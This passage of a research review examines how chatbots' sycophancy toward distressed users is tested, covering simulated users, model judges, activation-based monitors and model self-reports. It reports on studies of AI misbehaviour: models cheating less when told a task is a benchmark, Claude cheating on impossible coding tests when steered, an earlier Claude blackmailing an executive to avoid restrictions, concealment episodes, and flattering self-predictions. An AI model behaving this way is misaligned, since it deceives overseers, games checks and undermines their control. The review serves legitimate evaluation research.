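Aquilina and colleagues had two clinically trained raters check a sample of the messages written by their simulated users. The raters' labels agreed well with the intended level of distress (0.81) and moderately with the intended presence of a delusion (0.57). This shows that the simulated users mostly followed their instructions, but not that a person in crisis would write such messages, which the researchers describe as stylized.

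*AI Psychosis* (2026) bases its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts, so each one has a real person's style and concerns. But the researchers had none of these people's real chatbot conversations, so they couldn't check whether the simulated ones developed in the same way.

Simulated users are language models too, so they have dispositions of their own. An agreeable one may calm down as soon as the tested model gently corrects it, where a real person would take offense. Simulated users may also drift from their roles. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews evidence that models follow their instructions less well as conversations get longer, sometimes within eight rounds, and suggests that sycophancy may add to the problem. If a simulated user gradually stops expressing the delusion it was assigned, the tested model will seem to improve. A tester should therefore score the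 simulated user's messages as well as the tested model's replies.

Model judges raise a similar concern. If the judge and the tested model both learned from raters who liked agreeable replies, the judge may score too much agreement as normal. In the Aquilina study, the main judge was closely related to one of the six tested models, though two other judges led to the same conclusions. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had two research assistants and GPT-5 score 20-turn conversations for eight behaviors. The assistants' scores correlated at only 0.41 with each other, and each assistant agreed more closely with GPT-5 than with the other. That is reassuring about GPT-5's consistency, but GPT-5 may simply score like an average person, mistakes included.

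Kirgis and colleagues also found that a model's behavior depends on how testers reach it. Researchers usually use an API, which lets programs send messages to a model directly, while the public uses an app. GPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behavior through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in the app. GPT-5 behaved somewhat worse in the app. When the researchers repeated a test through the same API two months later, the results reversed, so a test result applies to one version of a product on a particular date.

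Finally, a model may behave better because it suspects a test. Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and testers can search it for such suspicions, but this may become less reliable. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the blogger cheema quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The blogger points out that Anthropic says little about whether this awareness made those choices better or worse.

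Another blogger, peralice (2026), measured the effect directly in a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. On a task that tempted models to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and the task had nothing to do with emotional conversation.

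The same comparison would be easy to make with a distressed user, by running every conversation with and without a line saying that it is a test. A large difference would mean that the model behaves differently when told it is being tested, so its ordinary score might be too favorable if it sometimes infers this on its own. A small difference is harder to interpret, because the line adds little if the model has already inferred that it is probably being tested.

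Real logs can also contain clues that a conversation is a test. *DelusionEval* replaced names with invented ones to protect users, and the software sometimes supplied a full name with a professional title. Few people write names that way to a chatbot, so a model might notice.

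## Reading persona drift and emotion from a model's activations

A rater sees only the words of a reply, but a tester who can run the model directly, or who works for its developer, can also measure how strongly its activations point along a direction for a trait, an emotion or a persona. However, conversations with upset users differ from calm ones in subject matter as well as in how well the model behaves, so the measurement may reflect only the subject matter.

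### Finding a direction and taking a projection

Suppose a tester wants to find a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to reassuring people too soon. The tester asks the model the same questions twice, once with instructions to reassure the user immediately and once with instructions to listen first, and averages the activations over each set of replies. A real model computes thousands of numbers for every token at each layer, or successive stage of its computation, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

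Say the reassuring replies average (5, 6) and the others average (2, 2). The direction is the difference, v = (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A reply with activations (a, b) then has the projection

(3a + 4b) / 5

Reassuring replies have an average projection of 7.8, and replies that listened first have an average of 2.8. A new reply with activations (4, 3) has a projection of 4.8, which we can interpret only by comparing it with those averages. It is slightly below their midpoint of 5.3, so the reply is a little more like the ones that listened first.

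A direction measures whatever differed between the two sets of replies. If a tester took the reassuring replies from conversations about bereavement and the others from conversations about kitchen renovation, the first number might rise with talk of death, and only the second with reassurance. A reply that discussed a funeral without reassuring anyone might then have activations of (8, 2) and a projection of 6.4, so the tester would wrongly flag it.

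A model may hardly use an emotion signal that can be read accurately from its activations. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) found directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models. A simple classifier given only the activations' projections onto these directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones 88.66% of the time with the smaller model and 90.70% with the larger. The researchers then removed the emotion directions from the activations while the models classified tweets themselves. The models' accuracy fell by only 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than when the researchers removed random directions, which changed the activations by a similar amount. Researchers therefore also steer models, adding a direction to the activations to see whether behavior changes.

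### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that separates the default assistant from other characters. They used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With another model's help, they drew up a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and five sets of instructions for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every set, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A model judge identified replies that didn't play the role, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest. They also had each model answer the questions as itself.

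The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's own replies minus the average over the roles. Both sets of replies answered the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels out. When the researchers looked for the main way the roles differed from each other, they found a similar line in all three models. Bards and ghosts were toward one end, reviewers and consultants were toward the other, and the default assistant was close to that second end.

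Steering a model along the axis changes its behavior. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it ordinarily replied that it was a language model from Alibaba. After the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it replied that it had been born in São Paulo.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) describes a similar axis but uses it only as a measuring scale, not as the one true direction for the assistant. Its results suggest that models use partly the same machinery to separate assistant replies from role-play and from stories. If so, a reading might fall just because a reply has become more like a story, and upset people often tell chatbots stories about their lives.

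To study drift, Lu and colleagues ran conversations in four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk about emotional problems, and philosophical talk about AI. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each area, and repeated the experiment with three different models playing the user. In coding and writing, the tested models moved slightly but stayed in their normal range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved much further from the assistant end. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users.

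The tested models had no system prompt, so the movement can't be explained by its instructions losing influence. Conversation length alone probably doesn't explain it either, since the coding conversations could run just as long.

Fifteen turns is short for a coding session, though. *ContextEcho* found substantial drift in some models over long sessions, measuring it from the replies themselves. In one test, the model must reply with a single command and no introduction, and a program checks whether it did. The results don't contradict each other, since the models and measures differed, but they mean coding isn't necessarily safe from drift.

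### Whether "drift" is the right word

Lu and colleagues also asked what determines a model's position on the axis. For each tested model, they converted about 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the position of the next reply. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

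These results suggest that the model's position at each reply depends mostly on the user's latest message, although the word "drift" implies a gradual slide. Positions were low after demands that the model reflect on its own workings and after vulnerable disclosures, such as a user describing how badly their hands had shaken in a pottery class. They were high after requests for checklists and technical explanations. If a user's messages become more emotional from turn to turn, the model's position will fall too, even if its earlier positions have no effect on later ones.

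One case study supports this reading. A user instructed Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it consistently gave out unethical information. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its position returned to the normal range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the attempts.

The 10% figure is easy to misread as evidence that messages barely move the model. Suppose the latest message determined the position completely, and positions on successive turns had a correlation of r. The latest message would then explain a share of the variation in movement equal to

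(1 − r) / 2

because the movement depends just as much on where the previous message had put the model. If r were 0.8, the share would be 0.10. So the low figure is about what one would expect if users' messages resemble the ones before them.

The history of the conversation could still matter. A user's twelfth message depends on the eleven replies before it, so the regression's estimate of the latest message's effect includes some of the effect of everything earlier. A tester could separate the two effects by sending the same message after a short conversation and a long one and comparing the projections. In the meantime, anyone who uses the axis as a monitor should check every reply, including the first, instead of waiting for a slow decline.

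### What a low position means for the user

Lu and colleagues tested whether a low position goes with worse replies. They gave the models one of the 275 roles and a harmless question, recorded the position of the reply, and then made a harmful request, such as one for ransomware attack strategies. They used 2,750 different openings and 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful request, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Position therefore accounts for 15–27% of the variation in compliance.

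Which character the model has moved toward also matters. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, so an alarm based on distance would flag both, but the demon was more often harmful.

In this experiment the models moved because they were told to play a role, and the harm was help with crimes. Neither resembles a sympathetic chatbot agreeing too readily with someone in distress. The closest evidence comes from two more case studies with simulated users. Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever, and Llama approved of another user's wish to leave the world behind. In both conversations the model's position fell as its replies got worse, and activation capping, which stops the position from falling below a set level, improved the replies. But the researchers presented these conversations because they went wrong, so the cases don't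 show how often a model's position falls as far while it gives an upset user good advice.

The alarm could go off when nothing is wrong. Lu and colleagues found that requests for a particular authorial voice lowered the position, so a widower who asks for help with a poem in his late wife's style could set it off even though the model is doing what he wants. Emotional disclosures also lowered the position, but the researchers didn't sort the replies into good and bad ones, so the reading may reflect the disclosure rather than the quality of the response.

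The axis could also miss sycophancy entirely. When Lu and colleagues steered models without post-training toward the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind and helpful. A chatbot that praises the woman for seeing her own part in the fight with her husband, and offers to draft her apology, is behaving much like a default assistant, so its position on the axis might be normal. Agreeing too readily can be a fault of the default persona itself, which a measure of distance from that persona isn't designed to detect.

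### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to particular emotions. They had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words, about 205,000 in all. Each story had to convey its emotion without naming it. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that also varied in emotionally neutral conversations, to reduce the influence of features unrelated to emotion.

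The stories differ in emotional content by design, so these vectors should respond to emotional subject matter. They seem to track what a situation implies as well as the words in it. In one test, a cheerful user reported taking Tylenol for pain and feeling great. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the "terrified" reading rose.

Where in the conversation a tester takes the reading matters a great deal. The researchers wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings at the last token before Claude's reply (0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted the emotional tone of its first 20 tokens better (0.87) than the readings at the end of the user's message did (0.59). A monitor that averaged over the whole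 conversation would mix the two, and could flag a calm, sensible reply because the user was frightened.

### The "loving" vector and excessive support

The emotion vector most relevant to sycophancy is "loving". Sofroniew and colleagues found that, in conversations meant to elicit sycophancy, it was consistently active in the most sycophantic parts of replies. In one conversation, the user believed their late grandfather was communicating by flickering the lights. The vector was strongly active while Claude wrote that the user was finding comfort in "a pattern that feels meaningful to you", and less active when Claude then explained that brains are good at finding patterns.

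The researchers describe the opening as overly supportive, but it does not endorse the claim that the grandfather is sending messages, and many counselors might begin the same way. The vector picked out the warm part of a fairly honest reply. Steering toward "loving" does make Claude more sycophantic, but that doesn't make a high reading evidence of a distorted reply.

High readings are also very common. The "loving" vector rose just before Claude's reply in all eight test conversations, including one with a user who had just learned that honey never spoils. It was also highly active with a user who had stopped talking to most people and wanted Claude to promise never to suggest spending less time together. Claude replied that it was concerned about the user's isolation, which is what a friend should say, but an alarm that went off whenever "loving" was high would have flagged that reply.

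### No lasting mood, and effects without emotional words

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state that could be read at any point in a conversation. They trained a classifier on dialogues in which a character's emotion was sometimes hidden or irrelevant to the topic. On new dialogues, it chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest readings had little emotional content. The classifier had probably learned quirks of the invented dialogues. Other detectors that perform well on text written for them could have the same problem.

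The researchers concede that a lasting state could exist in a form their method can't detect. They did find that earlier text influences later readings. When a user described an anniversary party, the "happy" reading just before Claude's reply was lower if the user had first said their marriage had been going badly than if they had said it had been going well, although the description of the party was identical. The transcript alone is enough to produce this difference, without anything like a mood. A tester who takes a single reading is therefore measuring one point in a conversation, not the model's general condition.

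The researchers gave Claude seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. It cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they added it at the same strength. On one task, Claude cheated in 30% of attempts without steering and in every attempt when the vector was added at a strength of 0.05. Yet the researchers saw no clear sign of desperation in its writing.

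So a pattern associated with an emotion can change what a model does without changing its tone, and a rater who looked only for emotional language would miss its influence. But the cheating was still visible in the code. An unwarranted endorsement is likewise visible in the text of a reply, so a rater can identify it without activations, though they may help explain why the model gave it.

A reading taken just before the model replies can identify a risky situation, but it can't show which reply will go wrong. In another test, an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid restrictions on its own work. The researchers ran six versions of the scenario, 50 times each. The "desperate" reading just before the reply tended to be higher in versions that led to more blackmail. But within each version, it was the same in all 50 attempts, because the model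 had read exactly the same text.

### What carries over to other models

Other researchers can't examine Claude's activations, so they have repeated parts of the work on open models. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) followed the same procedure with Llama 3.1 8B, again with 171 emotions and about 205,000 stories. Using the vectors, Hong correctly identified the intended emotion in 9 of 12 short messages that implied an emotion without naming it.

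Both studies also had the model choose between pairs of activities, such as helping someone or deceiving them. They turned the choices into chess-style ratings and tested whether emotion vectors could predict and change these ratings. The table compares the two models, with "blissful" as the positive emotion for Claude and "content" for Llama.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
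| Correlation of the positive emotion with ratings | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Correlation of "hostile" with ratings | −0.74 | −0.71 |
| Average change after adding the positive emotion | +212 | −4.6 |
| Average change after adding "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |

The correlations are almost identical, but steering had far smaller effects on Llama than on Claude, and in the opposite direction. Only 3 of the 35 emotions that Hong added changed the ratings in the expected direction. Hong attributes this to positive emotions making Llama rate unpleasant and harmful activities so much lower that the average fell. That could be right, though the Claude study used the same eight kinds of activity and had no such reversal. Hong also steered at only one layer, while the Claude study steered at several.

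From the correlations alone, a tester would have assumed that the vectors worked the same way in both models. So testers should steer a model with a direction before using the direction to explain that model's behavior.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found that the method of extraction matters as well. They repeated the procedure with two open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and compared the main pattern in the emotion vectors with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. The best correlations were 0.76 and 0.83, close to the 0.81 for Claude. But this pattern was clearest in the first half of Gemma's layers and then faded, while in Apertus it was nearly absent until the second half. A tester who copied the choice of layer from one model to the other could get a meaningless reading.

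The intensity of emotions was harder to recover. The correlation with people's ratings reached 0.41 to 0.45 with stories written by Gemma, but never exceeded 0.21 in either model with stories written by Apertus. A weak reading of agitation could therefore reflect dull stories in the extraction set rather than a calm conversation.

### An audit of clinician traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, studied traits much closer to the faults that supervisors look for in therapists. They chose 17 traits from research on clinical practice, including countertransference, and wrote 40 questions for each. The traits include premature reassurance, excessive validation, over-identification with the client, and empathy. They tested two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b.

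For each trait, they had a model answer questions once with instructions to show the trait and once with instructions to avoid it. They call the difference between the average activations a persona vector. They then added the vector at increasing strengths while the model answered questions, and a model judge scored how strongly each reply showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They called a trait "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and steering added no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it scored below 70 without steering and steering added at least 10 points. A trait was "intractable" if neither instructions nor steering produced a usable effect.

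Six traits were natural in both models: empathy, noticing strain in the relationship, staying steady under strong emotion, admitting mistakes, acknowledging uncertainty, and trustworthiness. The models' defaults matched a psychologist's judgment on 16 of the 17 traits. The psychologist, who hadn't seen the results, considered these six desirable and ten others undesirable, and none of the ten was natural. The one mismatch was an exploratory stance, meaning open-ended questions and a tolerance for uncertainty, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation.

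If the six natural traits had been chosen at random, the chance of all six being among the psychologist's seven would have been less than 1 in 1,700. But the match is weaker evidence than these odds suggest, because names like "premature reassurance" and "excessive validation" already imply that the trait is bad, so most psychologists would probably have agreed. A trait that isn't natural may also still be common. A model that scored 60 for premature reassurance would count as matching the psychologist's judgment, even though it might often soothe people too soon.

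The match also doesn't depend on activations, because it comes from the judge's scores for unsteered replies. The persona vectors weren't used for detection, but they show what the models could be pushed toward. Steering Qwen toward over-identification raised its score for that trait by an average of 37 points, and steering gpt-oss-20b toward excessive validation raised its score for that trait by 35. Zeng and colleagues didn't compare these gains with the effect of random vectors, so some of the increase could come from disturbing the model in general. Steering can also reduce the trait it is meant to increase, as when steering gpt-oss-20b toward empathy lowered its empathy score by 8 points.

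The judge, gpt-oss-20b, was also one of the two tested models, so it may have scored its own habits as normal. The researchers compared its scores with GPT-4.1-mini's on replies from a third model and found similar patterns, but only for evil, hallucination and sycophancy. None of these is among the 17 clinician traits.

All the questions were single messages, which is a particular problem for premature reassurance, because whether reassurance comes too soon depends on what the user has already had a chance to explain. If testers built a vector from these questions, it might detect any reassurance, premature or not. It could then raise a false alarm when a model tells a user on the tenth turn, after they have fully described their symptoms, that the symptoms are common and treatable.

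Even so, the method has an advantage over the emotion vectors because it contrasts two ways of responding to the same kind of question, rather than two emotional subjects. The vectors it produces are the most promising of the three instruments for detecting distortion, but someone would first have to test whether projections onto them identify distorted replies.

### Telling a distorted reply from a sad subject

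Testing any of these readings requires distorted and undistorted replies to both calm and upset users. The table gives invented average projections for a direction meant to detect excessive validation.

| User | Sound reply | Distorted reply |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 2 | 3 |
| Upset | 5 | 6 |

The user's distress adds 3 points here, and the distortion adds only 1. If the alarm were set at 4, the tester would flag the average reply to an upset user, sound or distorted, and would miss the average distorted reply to a calm one. The direction contains some information about distortion, but to use it the tester has to compare each reply with sound replies to similar messages.

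*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports such a shift in tests of a classifier for different kinds of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers had trained the classifier on activations from conversations whose prompts described a personality, so it might have learned to recognize the prompts. They tested it on scenarios without such descriptions and concluded that it was detecting a response to the situation. But removing the descriptions shifted the activations by a large constant amount, and the researchers also reported results after rescaling each set of activations separately. An alarm level that works with one system prompt may therefore fail with another.

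Comparing two kinds of reading on the same replies also helps. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) proposes this for episodes in which a Claude model concealed what it was doing. If patterns associated with concealment were strongly active while the emotion vectors stayed flat, emotion would be a poor explanation for the episodes. A tester could similarly compare readings from the "loving" vector and a sycophancy direction, using the paired replies by Pulipaka and colleagues, in which a justified reply and a flattering one have the same sympathetic opening. If a reading is equally high for both replies in a pair, it is detecting the sympathy they share.

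Even a reading that passes these tests could produce mostly false alarms, because distorted replies may be uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies to upset users are distorted, and a monitor flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. It would flag 40 distorted replies and 95 sound ones, so only about 30% of its alarms would be correct. That might be good enough for the use Sofroniew and colleagues suggest, in which emotion vectors serve as live monitors that could trigger extra scrutiny or a human review. But if a developer let the monitor change replies automatically, it would interfere with more than two sound replies for every distorted one.

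## Whether a model can report its own tendencies

Measuring activations requires access to a model's internals, but anyone can ask a chatbot whether it agrees too readily. Counseling researchers similarly ask therapists to rate their own reactions. A model's answer is useful only if it contains information about how that particular model treats users. The model might instead repeat what people write about AI, or play whatever role the question suggests.

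### Models as therapy clients

In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini with a procedure they call PsAIch. They told each model that it was a therapy client and asked about its past, relationships, failures and hopes, using questions from a website for therapists. They then gave each model about twenty psychological questionnaires written for people, on topics such as anxiety, depression and shame. Claude repeatedly declined the client role.

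The other three described their training as a painful life story. Gemini compared pretraining to waking up in a room with a billion televisions on, and called the later training its "Strict Parents." Grok described its restrictions as "invisible walls," and ChatGPT wrote about shame at misleading people. The researchers hadn't suggested any of these comparisons.

The questionnaire scores depended heavily on whether the questions were given one at a time or all together. The GAD-7 is a seven-question anxiety scale that runs from 0 to 21, and scores of 10 to 14 count as moderate anxiety in people. ChatGPT's Extended Thinking mode scored 12 when it received the questions one at a time and 0 when it received them all together. On a questionnaire about worry, its score fell from the maximum of 80 to the minimum of 16 with the same change.

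Khadangi and colleagues ran another 525 sessions to find out what the answers depended on. In 100 of these, they varied the interview and ended by asking the GAD-7 one question at a time.

| Interview | Role given to the model | Average GAD-7 score |
|---|---|---|
| Warm therapy | client | 13.1 |
| Cognitive therapy | client | 14.0 |
| Neutral structured interview | respondent | 0.04 |
| Therapy-style, with instructions to reject any misleading claim to feelings | none assigned | 0.00 |

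The models recognized the GAD-7 in all 100 sessions, so recognition can't explain the differences in their anxiety scores. The researchers attribute the differences to the interviewer's manner, but the model's role changed too, and scores were high only when the instructions made the model a client. Another of their experiments varied the model's role and the interviewer's warmth separately, although it counted themes in the answers instead of measuring anxiety. The therapy role increased the number of themes, while warmth had no clear overall effect. The high anxiety scores therefore probably come from playing a client.

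Khadangi and colleagues argue that a therapy script can't explain everything, because themes such as training, constraint and evaluation also appeared in a magazine-style interview and a performance review. This is evidence against a script specific to therapy. But models' training data also includes a great deal of text about how AI is trained and restricted, and the models could have learned a script from that.

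The themes were also easy to elicit. A mention of training or limits counted as a theme, although an accurate description of a language model would contain both. When the instructions required unemotional, third-person language, shame disappeared from the answers, but 99% still mentioned limits. The question that produced the most themes was "How do you relate to the people who evaluate or rely on you?", which is hard to answer without raising one.

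The researchers also report that the first answers contained 2.33 themes on average, so the themes don't need a long conversation to develop. The average was the same whether or not the model could see the earlier conversation, as expected, because there is no earlier conversation at the first question.

They suggest the pattern might contribute to sycophancy, but they didn't test whether it predicts how a model treats users. Without such a test, a high anxiety score is no reason to expect distorted replies.

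### Anxiety scores after distressing text

Researchers have also tested whether distressing stories, which a chatbot for upset users will often read, change a model's questionnaire answers. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, gave GPT-4 a 20-item questionnaire about current anxiety. Scores range from 20 to 80, and 45 or above counts as high in people. GPT-4 averaged 30.8 with no story. The average rose to 67.8 when each item came after a first-person account of a traumatic event, about 300 words long. It ranged from 61.6 for a car accident to 77.2 for a military story. Adding a relaxation exercise after the story lowered the average to 44.4.

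Neutral text raised the scores less than any of the trauma stories did, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect. But a model that reads "I" throughout a frightening story and then rates the statement "I am tense" may be answering for the narrator. Asking separately how the narrator felt would have helped to check this. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor for the scores, and they didn't measure whether GPT-4's replies to users became worse.

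An earlier study, *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023), used text that models wrote when asked for something that would make them feel anxious. Ben-Zion and colleagues report that only six of the study's 12 models answered the questionnaire consistently, and that all six scored higher after the anxious text than after neutral text.

Even GPT-4's anxiety score before it reads any distressing text depends on the questionnaire. *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024) reports moderate anxiety, while Ben-Zion and colleagues found low anxiety on a different scale. The model versions may also have differed, but a tester who saw only one of these results could easily mistake it for a fixed trait of GPT-4.

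### Ratings compared with activations

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' ratings of themselves with their activations. They generated 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight small and medium-sized open models. They found activation directions for four states, including one from sad to happy. After every turn, they asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer before the conversation continued.

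Over the ten turns, the models rated themselves happier on average, while their projections moved toward the sad end. Among the pairings of model and state with a significant positive relationship, the projection during the previous reply explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings, while the projection after the question, just before the model wrote its rating, explained 13.6%.

Asking the question changed the projection that the researchers wanted to measure, moving it by a median of 3.1 standard deviations from its value at the start of the next ordinary reply. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so a question doesn't have to be emotional to have this effect.

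Steering a model along a direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings weren't arbitrary. But the association between a model's ratings of itself and its ratings of the user was 0.27 to 0.38, almost as high as the 0.31 to 0.44 between its ratings of itself and of "the assistant." A low happiness rating in a sad conversation may therefore reflect the conversation rather than the model. The largest of these models had 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to leading models.

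### Whether models have inside information

Some of a model's statements about itself match its training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models could then state, "The code I write is insecure." This result is encouraging for asking models about their dispositions, which also come from training. But a model may describe a habit correctly without being able to report how often it occurs or what triggers it.

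A stricter test is whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model can. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, fine-tuned Llama 70B to predict features of its own replies to given prompts, such as the second character. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama's replies. On new kinds of prompts, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

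Since both models were trained on the same examples, Binder and colleagues conclude that each has information about itself that others can't get from its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this idea the privileged access hypothesis. Binder and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o again to change its behavior, without teaching it anything about the change. Its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time.

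Llama's advantage in predicting its own behavior disappeared for sycophancy. Llama predicted whether it would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o. Guessing would have given 50%, so Llama's sycophancy was fairly predictable, even by another model.

Models also did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting features of long replies, such as the sentiment of a movie review. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by internally computing the start of its reply. This would work for a word but not for several paragraphs, and replies to upset users are usually long.

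Later experiments haven't settled the question, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. In one kind of experiment, researchers steer a model with the direction for a concept and ask whether it notices anything. Martorell and Bianchi cite work in which models sometimes detected the concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets stricter conditions for calling such a report introspection. For example, the model must not have inferred the answer from its own earlier text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a negative result in which models predicted their own temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

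A model may also be better at predicting itself for reasons other than introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* points out that two models differ in their training and built-in tendencies, which could make each better at predicting itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) makes a similar objection to studies in which models explain their own activations better than other models can. A model already computes with its own activations, while another model first has to translate them. An accurate self-prediction would be useful to a tester whatever its source, but it would need to describe how the model tends to behave across hundreds of conversations, which is quite different from noticing a concept in its current activations.

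### Predicting how often a model gives in

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behavior. In their test of sycophancy, a model answered multiple-choice questions, and a user then insisted on a different answer. The researchers measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject, and asked it to predict those rates. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and ran three of them both with and without extra reasoning.

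The table shows how well different predictions matched the measured rates across 23 subjects. Each figure is an average correlation.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the test | 0.03 |
| The model on AI in general, from a description of the test | 0.19 |
| The model on itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.37 |
| The model on AI in general, after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
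| Other models on themselves, after seeing the exact questions | 0.43 |
| The rates measured in other models | 0.67 |

Seeing the questions made predictions much more accurate, but asking the model about itself didn't. The best predictor of how often a model gave in was how often other models did, which can be measured without asking the model anything. The models' predictions about themselves from the exact questions added a little accuracy beyond what other models' rates provided (a partial correlation of 0.21). That could reflect some self-knowledge, but Blandfort and Pawar caution that it could also come from reading the questions well.

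The models' answers about themselves were also flattering. Across six tests of harmful behavior, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI in general. On sycophancy, many predicted they would almost never give in. A developer would be wrong to take such an answer as reassurance.

Self-reports can seem much more accurate when the question and the test are in the same conversation. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions before testing whether they went along with other people's answers. Within one conversation, stated intentions correlated at 0.47 with sycophancy, about the same as for intentions and behavior in people. When the questions and the test were in separate conversations, the relationship collapsed. In the single conversation, the models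 had probably been acting consistently with their earlier answers, which were still in the context.

That collapse doesn't prove that the models lacked self-knowledge. The researchers compared runs of the same model with different settings, and a run that was more sycophantic in one conversation wasn't more sycophantic in the next, so there was little stable variation for a self-report to predict. Comparing different models avoids this problem, but the results aren't much better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between models' ratings of their own wordiness and the number of words they wrote. With 25 models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.23 to 0.47.

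### A test for emotional conversations

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether models can predict how often they over-agree with sad users. Blandfort and Pawar come closest, but their users weren't sad, and every question had a correct answer.

A tester could start with several hundred messages from sad users, grouped by situation, and write a calm version of each. In a separate conversation, the tester would show the model the messages and ask what percentage of its replies would contain an unwarranted endorsement. The model would need the judge's definition of that term, since it might otherwise count its own agreement as justified and predict zero. A second model would make the same predictions about the first. The tester would then collect the first model's replies in new conversations and measure the actual rates.

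The table gives invented percentages for the sad versions.

| Situation | Measured | Model's own prediction | Second model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight with a partner | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Trouble at work | 30 | 15 | 35 |
| Bereavement | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Worry about health | 10 | 5 | 10 |

If pᵢ is the predicted percentage for situation i, yᵢ is the measured one, and there are n situations, the average error is

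error = Σ|pᵢ − yᵢ| / n

The model's own predictions are off by 12.5 points on average and the second model's by 5, so the second model seems to be the better predictor. But the model's own predictions are exactly half the measured rates, so they correlate perfectly with them, compared with a correlation of 0.84 for the second model's. If the model underestimated itself this consistently, a tester could double its predictions to get the correct rates. Reporting both the error and the correlation would therefore distinguish a consistent flattering bias from an inability to predict the rates. Four situations are far too few to establish either, and with 100 replies per situation, a measured rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

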